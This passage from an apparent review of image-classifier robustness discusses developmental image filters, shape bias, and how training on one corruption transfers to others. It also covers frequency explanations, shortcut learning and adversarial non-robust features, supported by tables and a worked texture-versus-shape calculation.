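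The contrast filter uses a Fourier transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of waves, from broad gradients to fine stripes. It deletes every wave whose power is below a threshold:

$$T_t=\frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}$$

Here t is the age in months, P_max is the power of the strongest wave, and C_t is contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1. The setting β determines the filter's threshold at birth, and λ controls how quickly the threshold falls. If β is 0.0001 and C_t is 0, the filter deletes every wave with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power. As C_t approaches 1, the threshold approaches zero and faint detail returns.

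The colour filter mixes a grey copy of the picture with the original:

$$I_t=(1-S_t)\,I_{\text{grey}}+S_t\,I_{\text{colour}}$$

where S_t rises from 0 in a newborn to 1 in an adult.

### Effects on shape bias

Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50s for 300 passes and tried 48 combinations of settings on a small dataset. They kept three versions: DVD-S, which favours shape, DVD-P, which favours accuracy, and DVD-B, which balances the two. The versions differ mainly in the speed of development, but also in their contrast settings. In DVD-S, each pass covers one month of development, so 25 years take all 300 passes. Each pass covers two months in DVD-B and four in DVD-P, so they reach 25 years after 150 and 75 passes respectively.

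The team then applied the same settings to ecoset, which has 1.5 million images in 565 everyday categories. Shape bias was 0.34 for the baseline, 0.70 for DVD-P, 0.83 for DVD-B and 0.90 for DVD-S, compared with about 0.96 for adults. Shape bias also rose on ImageNet and, with DVD-B's settings, in eight other architectures, including two vision transformers.

DVD-P was slightly more accurate than the baseline on ecoset (65.0% against 63.0%), but DVD-B was 4.3 points less accurate. Ecoset uses categories such as "dog" instead of individual breeds, so DVD-P's result fits the idea that shape bias lowers accuracy on ImageNet because ImageNet requires fine distinctions. DVD-B's result suggests that fine distinctions are not the only reason shape bias can lower accuracy.

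The baseline already had a higher shape bias than a standard ResNet-50, which is not surprising given the cropping and colour experiments. Lu and colleagues trained every network without small crops and with random changes to the images' brightness, blur and sharpness. These shared augmentations cannot explain the difference between the baseline and the filtered networks.

To test for global shape, the team also used IllusionBench, a set of 6,874 pictures in which the elements of a scene form a hidden shape. A market street might form the outline of a cat. An ImageNet-trained DVD-S named the hidden shape in 36.2% of the pictures, compared with 8.7% for the baseline and 14.3% for a ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures. DVD-S still missed most of the shapes, but the ResNet-50 recognised far fewer, even though stylised training had given it a high shape bias.

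### Corruptions and adversarial perturbations

Lu and colleagues tested DVD-B on sixteen kinds of image damage, similar but not identical to those in ImageNet-C. When the damage was severe, DVD-B was about twice as accurate as the baseline under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate under damage such as pixelation and JPEG compression.

Some of this improvement comes from training on similar distortions, because the network had trained on strong blur, and the contrast filter resembles JPEG compression, which also removes faint detail. The gains under noise and weather are better evidence that the benefit transfers, since the filters add neither. Robustness mostly increased from DVD-P to DVD-B to DVD-S, in line with shape bias, but the amount of training on filtered pictures also increased, so the comparison cannot show that shape bias caused the robustness.

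DVD-B also did better against adversarial perturbations. Under the strongest version of an attack that takes one step in the direction that most increases the error, its accuracy was 40%, compared with 17% for the baseline. Under a stronger attack that takes many such steps, it was 39%, compared with 11%. However, both attacks were extremely small, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. One of the adversarially trained networks in the study was trained against perturbations nearly sixteen times as large. Lu and colleagues also count random noise as a "black-box attack", but it is closer to a corruption.

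### Which filters matter

The team retrained DVD-B with every combination of the three filters. Shape bias was 0.41 with the sharpness filter alone, 0.44 with sharpness and colour, 0.73 with contrast alone and 0.85 with all three. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the gap between contrast and the other two filters is large. Contrast also contributed most to robustness.

Lu and colleagues explain this by what each filter removes. Blur removes fine detail, whether strong or faint, including the sharp edges of objects. The contrast filter removes faint waves at every scale and keeps strong ones, which mostly carry the picture's large structure. The weak effect of blur matches Hermann and colleagues' results, in which blur alone raised shape bias by less than six points.

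### Does the order matter?

Lu and colleagues tested whether filtered images need to follow the order of human development by shuffling the ages at random. On average over three runs, the network trained in the natural order had a higher shape bias than the shuffled one from about 20 simulated months onwards. This comparison covered shape and texture answers, not accuracy on corrupted images.

In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how well networks classify corrupted images. Their networks learned features from videos of objects without using labels, and the team then trained a simple classifier on those features. One experiment changed only the colour of the training images, in five stages from nearly grey to full colour.

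| Order of training images | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|
| Grey to colour | 84.8 |
| The same stages, shuffled | 87.3 |
| Full colour throughout | 90.8 |
| Colour to grey | 94.1 |

The altered images accounted for 3.5 points of the six-point improvement over full colour, and their order accounted for the other 2.5. Reversing the order gave worse results than leaving the images unaltered. But the reversed schedule also ended with ten passes over nearly grey images, and a network may do best on images like those it saw last.

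Order had a larger effect when Cai and colleagues trained four networks on video from a camera worn by an infant. The networks saw filtered images for the first 30% of training and ordinary augmentations after that. On corrupted ImageNet pictures, corruption error was 7 to 23 points lower with the natural order than with the shuffled order. The shuffled order did worse than ordinary training in all four cases. The natural order did better than ordinary training in three cases and tied in the fourth, but its training also included an extra objective that makes the features of neighbouring video frames similar.

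Other results suggest that a schedule doesn't help. Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, trained AlexNets on sixteen classes of ImageNet pictures. One group was trained on strongly blurred pictures that became sharper in steps, with only sharp pictures in the last 20 of 60 passes. These networks recognised blurred pictures barely better than networks trained without blur. Another group was trained on a mix of blurred and sharp pictures throughout, and came close to people's accuracy on blurred pictures, although its texture bias fell only slightly. The likely reason for the difference is that networks lose the ability to recognise blurred pictures when training no longer includes them. DVD-B may avoid this loss because contrast sensitivity matures slowly, which keeps the contrast filter active for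 longer than the blur.

A fixed order is not necessary for large gains either. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, trained eight architectures on images with a blur of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 pixels, chosen at random each time. Shape bias rose substantially, though not to human levels, and accuracy improved under most of the corruptions in ImageNet-C. A milder mixture, in which most images were sharp, produced only a small shift towards shape. The strength and variety of the blur may explain why Jang and Tong found a larger effect on shape bias than Yoshihara and colleagues, who used a single level of blur.

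### Whether a schedule is a data fix

The developmental diet counts as a data fix because its schedule changes how the images are altered from one pass to the next, while the loss and the labels stay the same. One could prepare all the filtered images before training, since the filters depend on the simulated age and not on the network's weights.

Image order fits the category less well. A shuffled schedule uses the same pictures and the same loss as the natural order, so any difference between the two must come from the path the weights take during training. Hermann and colleagues found a similar effect from the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. With the images and objective unchanged, ResNet-50s trained on sixteen broad classes gave shape answers most often at the highest rate that still allowed reliable training, and texture answers most often at the lowest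 rate tested.

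## Training on one corruption and testing on another

The most direct data fix is to add the corruption to the training images. This works very well when the test uses the same corruption, but a deployed classifier also receives images with corruptions it wasn't trained on. The fix's practical value therefore depends on how far training on one corruption carries over to others. Two well-known studies, from 2018 and 2020, reached nearly opposite conclusions about this.

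### Networks trained on a single distortion

Geirhos and colleagues ran the first of these experiments in August 2018, in the study that introduced the sixteen-category comparison with people. They trained ResNet-50s from scratch on nine versions of the same photographs. One version was unaltered, and the others were changed by greyscale conversion, reduced contrast, blur, high-pass filtering (which keeps only fine detail), phase noise (which shifts the waves that make up a picture), rotation, uniform noise or salt-and-pepper noise. The last two look much alike to people, but uniform noise adds a random amount between two fixed limits to every pixel, while salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white.

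Each network trained on one version of the images for 100 passes, with the distortion's strength drawn at random from the levels used in the test. Each network then beat people by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on, except for salt-and-pepper noise, where there were no human scores to compare. A ResNet-50 with standard training can therefore handle heavy distortion, as long as it was trained on that distortion.

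Training on one distortion rarely helped with others. Compared with a network trained on ordinary photographs, a network trained on a single distortion did slightly better on a few of the others and worse on some. On each of the two kinds of noise, every network that had not trained on that kind was close to chance, including the one trained on the other kind.

More variety in training didn't solve the problem. Nine more networks trained half the time on photographs with uniform noise and half the time on one other version of the photographs. They improved, even on a few distortions they had not seen, but they had also trained for 200 passes instead of 100. A network trained on uniform noise alone also improved with the longer training, so the extra passes may explain most of the gain.

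Each of the last two networks trained on eight of the nine versions and left out a different kind of noise. Both reached high accuracy on those eight, but only 11 to 14% on the omitted noise, where guessing gives 6.25%. A network trained only on that noise scored above 70%, so the noisy pictures still contained enough information to classify them. The two omitted kinds of noise were among the hardest distortions in the study, and the experiment doesn't show whether leaving out blur or rotation would have had the same effect.

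### Tuned Gaussian noise

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, got much better results from noise. They started with a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on the average loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(\mathrm{clip}(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

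Here δ is Gaussian noise, a random amount drawn separately for each pixel from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the clip function sets any value outside that range to the nearer limit. Only half the images in each batch received noise.

The team tuned the strength of the noise. The best σ was about 0.5, stronger than any Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, where σ runs from 0.08 to 0.38. One fixed strength also worked better on the other corruptions than a mixture of strengths.

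The table compares this network with a standard one and with the network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on both stylised and ordinary photographs. The averages for the four groups come from the paper's rounded scores for individual corruptions.

| Accuracy | Standard training | Stylised and ordinary images | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 76.1% | 74.6% | 75.9% |
| ImageNet-C, all fifteen corruptions | 39.2% | 45.2% | 49.4% |
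| ImageNet-C without the three noises | 42.3% | 46.6% | 47.1% |
| Noise | 27% | 39% | 58% |
| Blur | 35% | 39% | 43% |
| Weather | 46% | 49% | 48% |
| Digital | 46% | 52% | 52% |

The overall figure of 49.4% overstates how well the method transfers to new corruptions, because Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions. The three noises account for about 6.4 of the 10.2 points gained. The rise of 4.8 points on the other twelve corruptions is a fairer measure, and it is close to the 4.3 points gained with stylised images. In Rusak and colleagues' table, noise training is ahead of stylised training on six of those twelve corruptions, behind on five and level on one, although they write that it is better on almost all of them.

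Training with random noise therefore helped about as much as training on stylised images. This doesn't rule out the shape explanation, since noise also hides fine texture, and Hermann and colleagues found that it raises shape bias somewhat. But the two methods help with different corruptions. A network trained on both reached about 52% on ImageNet-C, and its average on the weather corruptions rose to 55%.

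Training on one noise also helped with other noises, which contradicts the 2018 result. Training on speckle noise, which is stronger in bright areas and is not among the fifteen test corruptions, raised a network's accuracy from 29% to 55% on Gaussian noise and from 24% to 49% on impulse noise, the colour version of salt-and-pepper noise. In another test, the team increased the noise on each picture until the network made a mistake. Training with Gaussian noise almost doubled the typical amount of uniform noise needed to cause an error, from a change of about 0.10 per pixel to about 0.19. The figures for Gaussian noise itself were nearly the same.

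### Why the two studies disagree

The experiments differ in at least four ways.

| | Geirhos and colleagues | Rusak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the test noise | up to very heavy | ImageNet-C levels |
| Unaltered images in training | a small share | half of each batch |
| Starting point | random weights | a network trained on ImageNet |
| Classes | 16 | 1,000 |

Rusak and colleagues point to the severity of the noise, which is probably the main reason. At its strongest, the salt-and-pepper noise in the 2018 study replaced 95% of the pixels. The 2018 team also turned pictures grey and cut their contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise, which makes the noise about 3.3 times as strong relative to the picture. The network that never trained on uniform noise had seen grey pictures and low-contrast pictures, but the test combined both changes with the noise. A standard network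 was near chance on these images, but it still classifies about 27% of images correctly under the noises in ImageNet-C, which has 1,000 classes. The noise training in 2020 therefore extended an ability that the network already partly had.

The level of a corruption matters even when its kind stays the same. *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026) varies the corruption level in both training and testing and finds that the best training level is about the same as the test level.

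The small number of classes is unlikely to be the cause. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues ran a similar leave-one-out experiment in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), using CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs in ten classes. For each of thirteen corruptions, they trained on all the others at the same severity and tested on the omitted one. Accuracy ranged from 85% to 95%. On impulse noise, it was 90%, compared with 54% for a standard network. For most omitted corruptions, the training set included similar ones, such as other types of noise, but this was also true of each noise in the 2018 study.

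Fine-tuning and including unaltered images in training probably affect the size of the gain. Rusak and colleagues also trained with noise from scratch and got worse results than with fine-tuning. Ford and colleagues (2019), who trained a different network from scratch and added noise to every image, found only a small improvement. But neither factor easily explains why accuracy in the 2018 study was close to chance. Nobody has repeated that experiment while changing one factor at a time, so we don't know how much each contributes.

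### The frequency account

Training on noisy images helps with some corruptions that look nothing like noise, such as blur, but not with others, such as fog. Yin and colleagues explain this pattern in terms of frequency. Low frequencies make up a picture's broad gradients, and high frequencies make up its edges and fine detail.

Most of the energy in natural photographs is in the low frequencies. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, so it masks fine detail first. A network trained on noisy images learns to rely less on that detail. Blur removes much of the same detail, so this network should lose less accuracy under blur. Fog and low contrast mostly change the low frequencies, which the network now relies on more, so it should do worse on those corruptions.

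To place a corruption on this scale, Yin and colleagues subtracted the original image x from the corrupted image c(x) and measured how much of the difference lies in the high frequencies:

$$\frac{\|H(c(x)-x)\|^2}{\|c(x)-x\|^2}$$

H is a filter that keeps only high-frequency waves, and the double bars denote the size of what remains. The fraction is near 1 when the corruption mainly changes fine detail and near 0 when it mainly changes broad gradients. The gain from noise training tended to grow with this fraction on the CIFAR-10 corruptions.

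The team also directly changed which frequencies the networks used, by filtering out either fine detail or broad gradients before images reached them. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet images.

| Test images | Standard training | Noise training | Fine detail removed | Broad gradients removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 76.2% | 74.3% | 70.8% | 75.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 69.6% | 49.0% | 39.8% |
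| Frosted-glass blur | 41.9% | 52.2% | 60.0% | 34.6% |
| Defocus blur | 50.2% | 52.9% | 58.0% | 44.1% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 47.4% | 40.3% | 64.6% |
| Low contrast | 44.5% | 35.8% | 34.7% | 49.1% |

Removing fine detail changed accuracy in the same direction as noise training in every row, and removing broad gradients had the opposite effect on all five corruptions. This is good evidence for the account because the filters add no noise. The fact that standard networks use fine detail also supports the account. A network trained and tested on images with only the highest frequencies, which people can barely see, still classified more than 50% of ImageNet correctly.

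Noise training can do little damage under fog and low contrast, though. In the experiment by Rusak and colleagues, it lowered accuracy on fog only from 46% to 44% and left accuracy on low contrast at 39%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by only 0.2 points, although *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) describes a considerable loss on such images as usual for this kind of training. Yin and colleagues added noise of varying strength to every training image, while Rusak and colleagues left half of them unaltered. Training on unaltered images encourages a network to keep using fine detail when it is reliable, which may be why the trade-off was so much smaller.

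Frequency also fails to predict some results. Yin and colleagues made random noise with the same average frequencies as the fog corruption and trained a network on it. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves but less robust to actual fog. At the highest severity, its accuracy was 46%, compared with 74% for standard training. Yin and colleagues suggest that photographs carry so much of their information in the low frequencies that a network cannot learn to ignore them. Fog is also a pale haze with a particular structure that random noise with the same frequencies lacks.

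Frequency doesn't explain the failure in 2018 either. Uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise both alter each pixel independently, so both spread over all frequencies. If frequency explained the failure, training on one should have helped with the other.

Yin and colleagues suggested more varied augmentation as a way around the trade-off. They tested AutoAugment, which applies combinations of simple changes such as rotations and colour shifts. Its designers had chosen the combinations to raise clean accuracy, not robustness. Yin's team removed the brightness and contrast changes because they appear in the test. On the CIFAR-10 corruptions, AutoAugment raised average accuracy from 77% to 86%, while noise training raised it to 83%. AutoAugment improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation.

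### How similar is an augmentation to a corruption?

Removing exact matches between training and test corruptions may not be enough. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained networks on images made by overlaying several altered copies of a photograph. When the alterations were geometric, such as small shifts, the networks became much better at classifying motion-blurred images. Colour changes brought no such gain. None of the training sets contained blur, but overlaid shifted copies of a photograph look blurred.

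To measure this kind of similarity, Mintun and colleagues used the last hidden layer of a network trained with only the default augmentation. They described any alteration t by its average effect on that layer's responses:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

where f̂(x) is the list of responses to image x, and the average runs over 100 images. Two alterations are similar if they push the responses in about the same direction by about the same amount.

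An augmentation method produces many different alterations, so the team also needed a distance between a whole method and a corruption. They took the smallest one:

$$d=\min_{a\in A}\ \big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\|$$

A is a sample of 100,000 alterations from the method, and the expectation is the average over 100 random versions of the corruption. If a method produced three alterations at distances of 9, 8 and 1 from motion blur, d would be 1.

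They chose the minimum distance rather than the average because a network needs very few relevant examples. In one experiment, they trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until almost none of the training images contained impulse noise, whereas the average distance would have grown steadily as the share of impulse noise fell.

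The team then built 512 augmentation methods from every combination of nine simple changes and trained a network with each. For twelve of the fifteen CIFAR-10 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so methods that came closer to a corruption usually did better on it. Brightness was one of the exceptions. Some matches were not obvious. Solarising a picture, which inverts its bright pixels, helped with impulse noise, probably because both put stray bright pixels into the image.

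### New corruptions that look different

If similarity explains much of the success on ImageNet-C, the gains should shrink on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues made 30 new corruptions, including warps, blurs, colour distortions and noises, and kept the ten furthest from ImageNet-C in their feature space to form ImageNet-C̄. They adjusted the severities so that a standard network makes about as many errors on ImageNet-C̄ as on ImageNet-C, and fixed the selection before looking at results for any other augmentation.

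All the networks in the next table are ResNet-50s. Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to square patches of each picture. AugMix overlays several copies of a picture, each altered by a chain of simple changes. DeepAugment distorts pictures by passing them through a randomly altered image-processing network.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C̄ | Reduction on ImageNet-C | Reduction on ImageNet-C̄ |
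|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylised and ordinary images | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method helped less on the new corruptions. Adding noise in patches lost almost nine-tenths of its benefit, while AugMix and DeepAugment, which produce much more varied pictures, kept more than half. The DeepAugment networks came from another team and had different training settings, so their figures are less comparable. The new set is not simply harder, since five networks whose robustness came mainly from other sources, such as their architecture or a larger training set, did between 1.1 points worse and 3.4 points better on it.

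Two-thirds of the gain from training on stylised images disappeared on the new corruptions. This fits poorly with the shape explanation, because most of the gain should have remained if a preference for shape protected a network against corruptions in general. Stylised training lowered the error on four of the ten new corruptions and raised it on six, though most of the increases were small. Mintun and colleagues suggest that it mainly helps against high-frequency corruptions, which are less common in the new set.

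Ten corruptions are a small sample. Without two of them, a standard network's error would be 57.4%, and AutoAugment (57.3%) and Patch Gaussian (57.2%) would barely improve on it. One of the two corruptions, a scattering of dark pixels, resembles impulse noise, and the team acknowledges that the large distance their measure gave it may be a mistake.

Mintun and colleagues compare augmentations to the training examples in ordinary machine learning, and corruptions to the test examples. By this analogy, ImageNet-C has only fifteen test examples, and researchers have tuned their methods on them for years. Mintun and colleagues recommend a separate set of corruptions, unlike these fifteen, for the final test. The four extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C for tuning are too similar to the fifteen to serve as that test.

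### Held-out corruptions since 2023

Later results mostly show the same partial carry-over. Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, trained networks on nineteen strong image alterations and found only limited gains on three others. Siedel and colleagues (2025) tested their networks on both the standard corruptions and the dissimilar ones. These are their accuracies on CIFAR-100.

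| Added to training | Standard corruptions | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.1% | 46.7% |
| Blanked-out rectangles | 48.8% | 52.3% |
| Blanked-out rectangles and noise | 62.4% | 55.9% |
| Blended and pasted images | 53.0% | 58.1% |
| TrivialAugment | 65.0% | 58.6% |
| Generated images, stylisation and TrivialAugment | 71.1% | 61.6% |

Adding noise to the blanked-out rectangles gained 13.6 points on the standard corruptions but only 3.6 on the dissimilar ones. Siedel and colleagues had excluded from training every type of noise that appears in either test, but the standard test was still not a fair guide to new corruptions. Blending and pasting training images, which also mixes their labels, gained 4.9 points on the standard corruptions and 11.4 on the dissimilar ones. The ranking of methods therefore depends heavily on which set of corruptions researchers use.

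The broadest combination, in the last row, gained 23.0 points on the standard corruptions and 15.0 on the dissimilar ones, about two-thirds as much. On a 200-class set of small ImageNet images, it gained 24.6 and 13.7 points, respectively.

Some recent work uses a less strict test. In *BIRD* (2025), which transfers robustness from one network to another, the first network trains on the fifteen main corruptions and the second is tested on the four extra ones. Two of those four, speckle noise and Gaussian blur, closely resemble corruptions in the training set. Papers from 2026 still express both views of augmentation. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) notes that training on specific corruptions fails on unseen ones, while *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes augmentation as a dominant approach that "consistently improves robustness".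 Both descriptions fit the evidence, since the first concerns training on particular corruptions and the second covers much broader augmentation.

When a network is trained on pictures from the web, it is hard to say which corruptions its training data lacked. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched a web collection of 400 million pictures and easily found noisy, blurred, foggy and compressed ones like those in ImageNet-C. They therefore designed six very artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or breaking it into bent vertical lines. By a standard measure of the distance between two image collections, the new set was about 70 units from the web pictures, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C.

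Before fine-tuning on these six distortions, a large vision transformer correctly sorted between 25% and 88% of the pictures into sixteen categories, depending on the distortion. After fine-tuning, it scored between 67% and 98%. Fine-tuning on specific distortions therefore still helps a great deal, as it did in 2018. But even before fine-tuning, the transformer scored far above the near-chance results of the 2018 networks on unseen noise, although its training data probably contained nothing like these pictures.

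## The argument for changing the objective, and its limits

Even broad augmentation loses part of its benefit on corruptions unlike those in training. One response is to make the training images more varied still. Another is to argue that the images are the wrong thing to fix:

1. The possible corruptions are unlimited, so nobody can train on all of them.
2. Training on some corruptions does not protect a network against the rest.
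3. Training that minimises average error rewards any cue that predicts the label, however fragile the cue is.
4. Therefore the objective must change.

These steps come from different papers. Geirhos and colleagues supplied the first two in their 2018 experiments on single distortions, where they called the space of possible distortions "literally unlimited". They gave the example that people who have never seen a shower of confetti can still recognise objects at a carnival parade, and a self-driving car should be able to do the same. They left the cause of the failure open and suggested shape bias, or copying how the visual system adjusts its sensitivity, as possible remedies, but they did not call for a new objective.

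The claim about average error is common. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) write in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that minimising training error leads machines into "recklessly absorbing all the correlations found in training data". *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) makes the same point about networks that can recognise which camera took a picture. The conclusion comes from research on adversarial perturbations, where Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) state in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that minimising average error is "no longer sufficient" once someone may tamper with the images.

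The unlimited number of corruptions is, by itself, weak evidence for changing the objective. The number of possible cat photographs is also unlimited, and networks recognise new ones after training on a finite sample. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that protection against one corruption does not carry over to others. The evidence supports only a weaker version of this claim, since the broadest augmentations keep more than half of their benefit on dissimilar corruptions.

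### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-known account of why networks pick up fragile cues. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test images from the same source as the training images but fails under other conditions. For example, a network that learned to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had higher rates than others.

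Their toy example has two classes, stars and moons. In training, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules separate the classes perfectly: the object's shape, its position, and the number of white pixels, because the moons are smaller. A simple network learned position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing when stars and moons could appear anywhere.

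People expect a classifier to use shape, but nothing in the training images marks shape as the intended rule. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) lists three competing definitions of a shortcut: a feature that fails when the data change, one with no causal link to the label, and one that small perturbations can destroy. It adds that a feature is a shortcut only relative to another feature, and that this shows up on images where the two conflict. Texture is then a shortcut relative to shape if the network was supposed to use shape.

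The 2020 paper by Geirhos and colleagues is often used to support changing the objective, but it lists the loss as only one of four influences on what a network learns, along with the architecture, the training data and the optimisation method. The network in the toy example was fully connected, with a separate weight for every pixel in each unit. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a convolutional network could not have used position at all, because it applies the same filters everywhere. In this example, changing the architecture is enough, without changing the pictures or the loss.

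They do criticise the usual loss, cross-entropy, for encouraging a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. They also expect little from just collecting more photographs, since large datasets contain systematic biases too. But they cite stylised training as a case where altering the images to block a particular shortcut worked.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues provide the strongest experimental evidence that standard training uses fragile cues even when sturdier ones are available. They define a feature as any number computed from an image, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they measure how useful a feature f is, and how useful it remains when an adversary may change the image:

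$$\text{usefulness}=\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\qquad\qquad \text{robust usefulness}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]$$

The set Δ(x) contains the permitted perturbations of image x, and the infimum corresponds to the most damaging one. A non-robust feature has clearly positive usefulness but negative robust usefulness, so it helps classify ordinary images, but an adversary can perturb images to make it mislead the classifier.

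To find out whether such features are enough for classification, the team built a training set in which nothing else pointed to the label:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a target class, such as "cat".
2. Change the pixels very slightly until a standard network answers "cat". A person still sees a dog.
3. Label the image "cat", and do the same for the whole training set.
4. Train a new network on these images in the standard way, and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

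The target class was random in one version and followed a fixed rule in the other, so that every dog became a "cat". The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images from CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into a few broad classes.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
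| Perturbed, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule is the harder test because a network that had learned from what people can see in the pictures would have called ordinary dogs "cats" and got nearly everything wrong. The new network scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, so it must have learned a great deal from perturbations that people barely notice. Those perturbations contain patterns that also occur in real cat photographs.

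The result covers tiny adversarial changes and doesn't show that the same features explain failures under fog or blur. It also doesn't explain all adversarial perturbations. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates out "adversarial bugs", which use no predictive feature and exploit a flaw in one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had acknowledged that such cases exist.

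Their other main experiment complicates the case for a new objective. They used an adversarially trained network to rebuild the training set. For each photograph, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the network's last hidden layer responded as it did to the photograph. The rebuilt images therefore contained mainly the features that the robust network used. A new network trained on them with the ordinary loss was accurate and fairly robust to adversarial perturbations. When they rebuilt the images with a standard network instead, a new network trained on those images was accurate but had almost no robustness.

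Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial vulnerability is partly a property of the dataset, not only of the training method. But they could make their robust dataset only because they already had a network trained with a robust objective. The experiment shows that images can transfer robustness from one network to another, but not how to produce such images without first changing the objective.

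### Two cues that predict the label

A small calculation shows what follows from the claim about average error. Suppose a classifier has to separate cats from dogs using two cues. Texture points to the right label in 98% of training images and shape in 90%, and the two cues err independently of each other. Write t = +1 if the texture looks like a cat's and −1 if it looks like a dog's, and define s in the same way for shape. With equally many cats and dogs, the lowest possible cross-entropy loss belongs to the classifier that reports the true probabilities, whose log-odds are

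$$\log\frac{P(\text{cat}\mid t,s)}{P(\text{dog}\mid t,s)}=t\log\frac{0.98}{0.02}+s\log\frac{0.90}{0.10}\approx 3.89\,t+2.20\,s$$

If an image has a cat's shape and a dog's texture, the total is 2.20 − 3.89 = −1.69, and the classifier predicts "dog" with a probability of about 84%. Its prediction always matches the texture, and shape changes only its confidence, so its accuracy on ordinary images is 98%.

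In this example, a misleading texture lowers accuracy far more than a missing one. If a corruption replaces each texture with a random one, the classifier still follows texture, which is now right only half the time. Accuracy falls to 50%, even though shape would have given the right answer in 90% of these images. If the corruption instead erased the texture, so that t = 0, the classifier would rely on shape and accuracy would be 90%.

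Changing the training images can fix this without touching the loss. If a share q of them have random textures, texture agrees with the label in this proportion of the set:

$$0.98\,(1-q)+0.50\,q=0.98-0.48\,q$$

Texture's accuracy drops below shape's 90% when q exceeds 0.08/0.48, or one sixth. Above that threshold, the classifier follows shape when the two cues conflict. Its accuracy on images with random textures rises from 50% to 90%, while its accuracy on clean images falls from 98% to 90%.

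The eight-point loss is expected, because texture predicts the label in ordinary images and a classifier that ignores it has to do worse on them. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the same trade-off in trained networks. The shortcut still helps on test data from the same source as the training data, so a network that relies on it less can lose accuracy there while becoming more robust.

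Average-error training rewards any cue that is predictive in the training set, but changing the training data can make a cue less predictive. The behaviour of average-error training therefore does not by itself show that a new objective is needed.

### A network that can detect altered images

The calculation assumed that the classifier treats all images alike. But repainted or noisy images usually look different from ordinary ones, and a network can learn to tell them apart. It can then rely on texture in images that look ordinary and on shape in images that look altered.

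Training favours a classifier that switches between following texture and following shape. If half the training images have random textures, a classifier that always follows shape gets 90% of the set right. One that switches gets 98% of the ordinary half and 90% of the altered half right, or 94% overall. It also avoids the loss of accuracy on clean images. But it runs into trouble when a new corruption scrambles texture without setting off the detector.

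| Rule | Ordinary images | Random texture, detected | Random texture, not detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow texture | 98% | 50% | 50% |
| Follow shape | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Switch between them | 98% | 90% | 50% |

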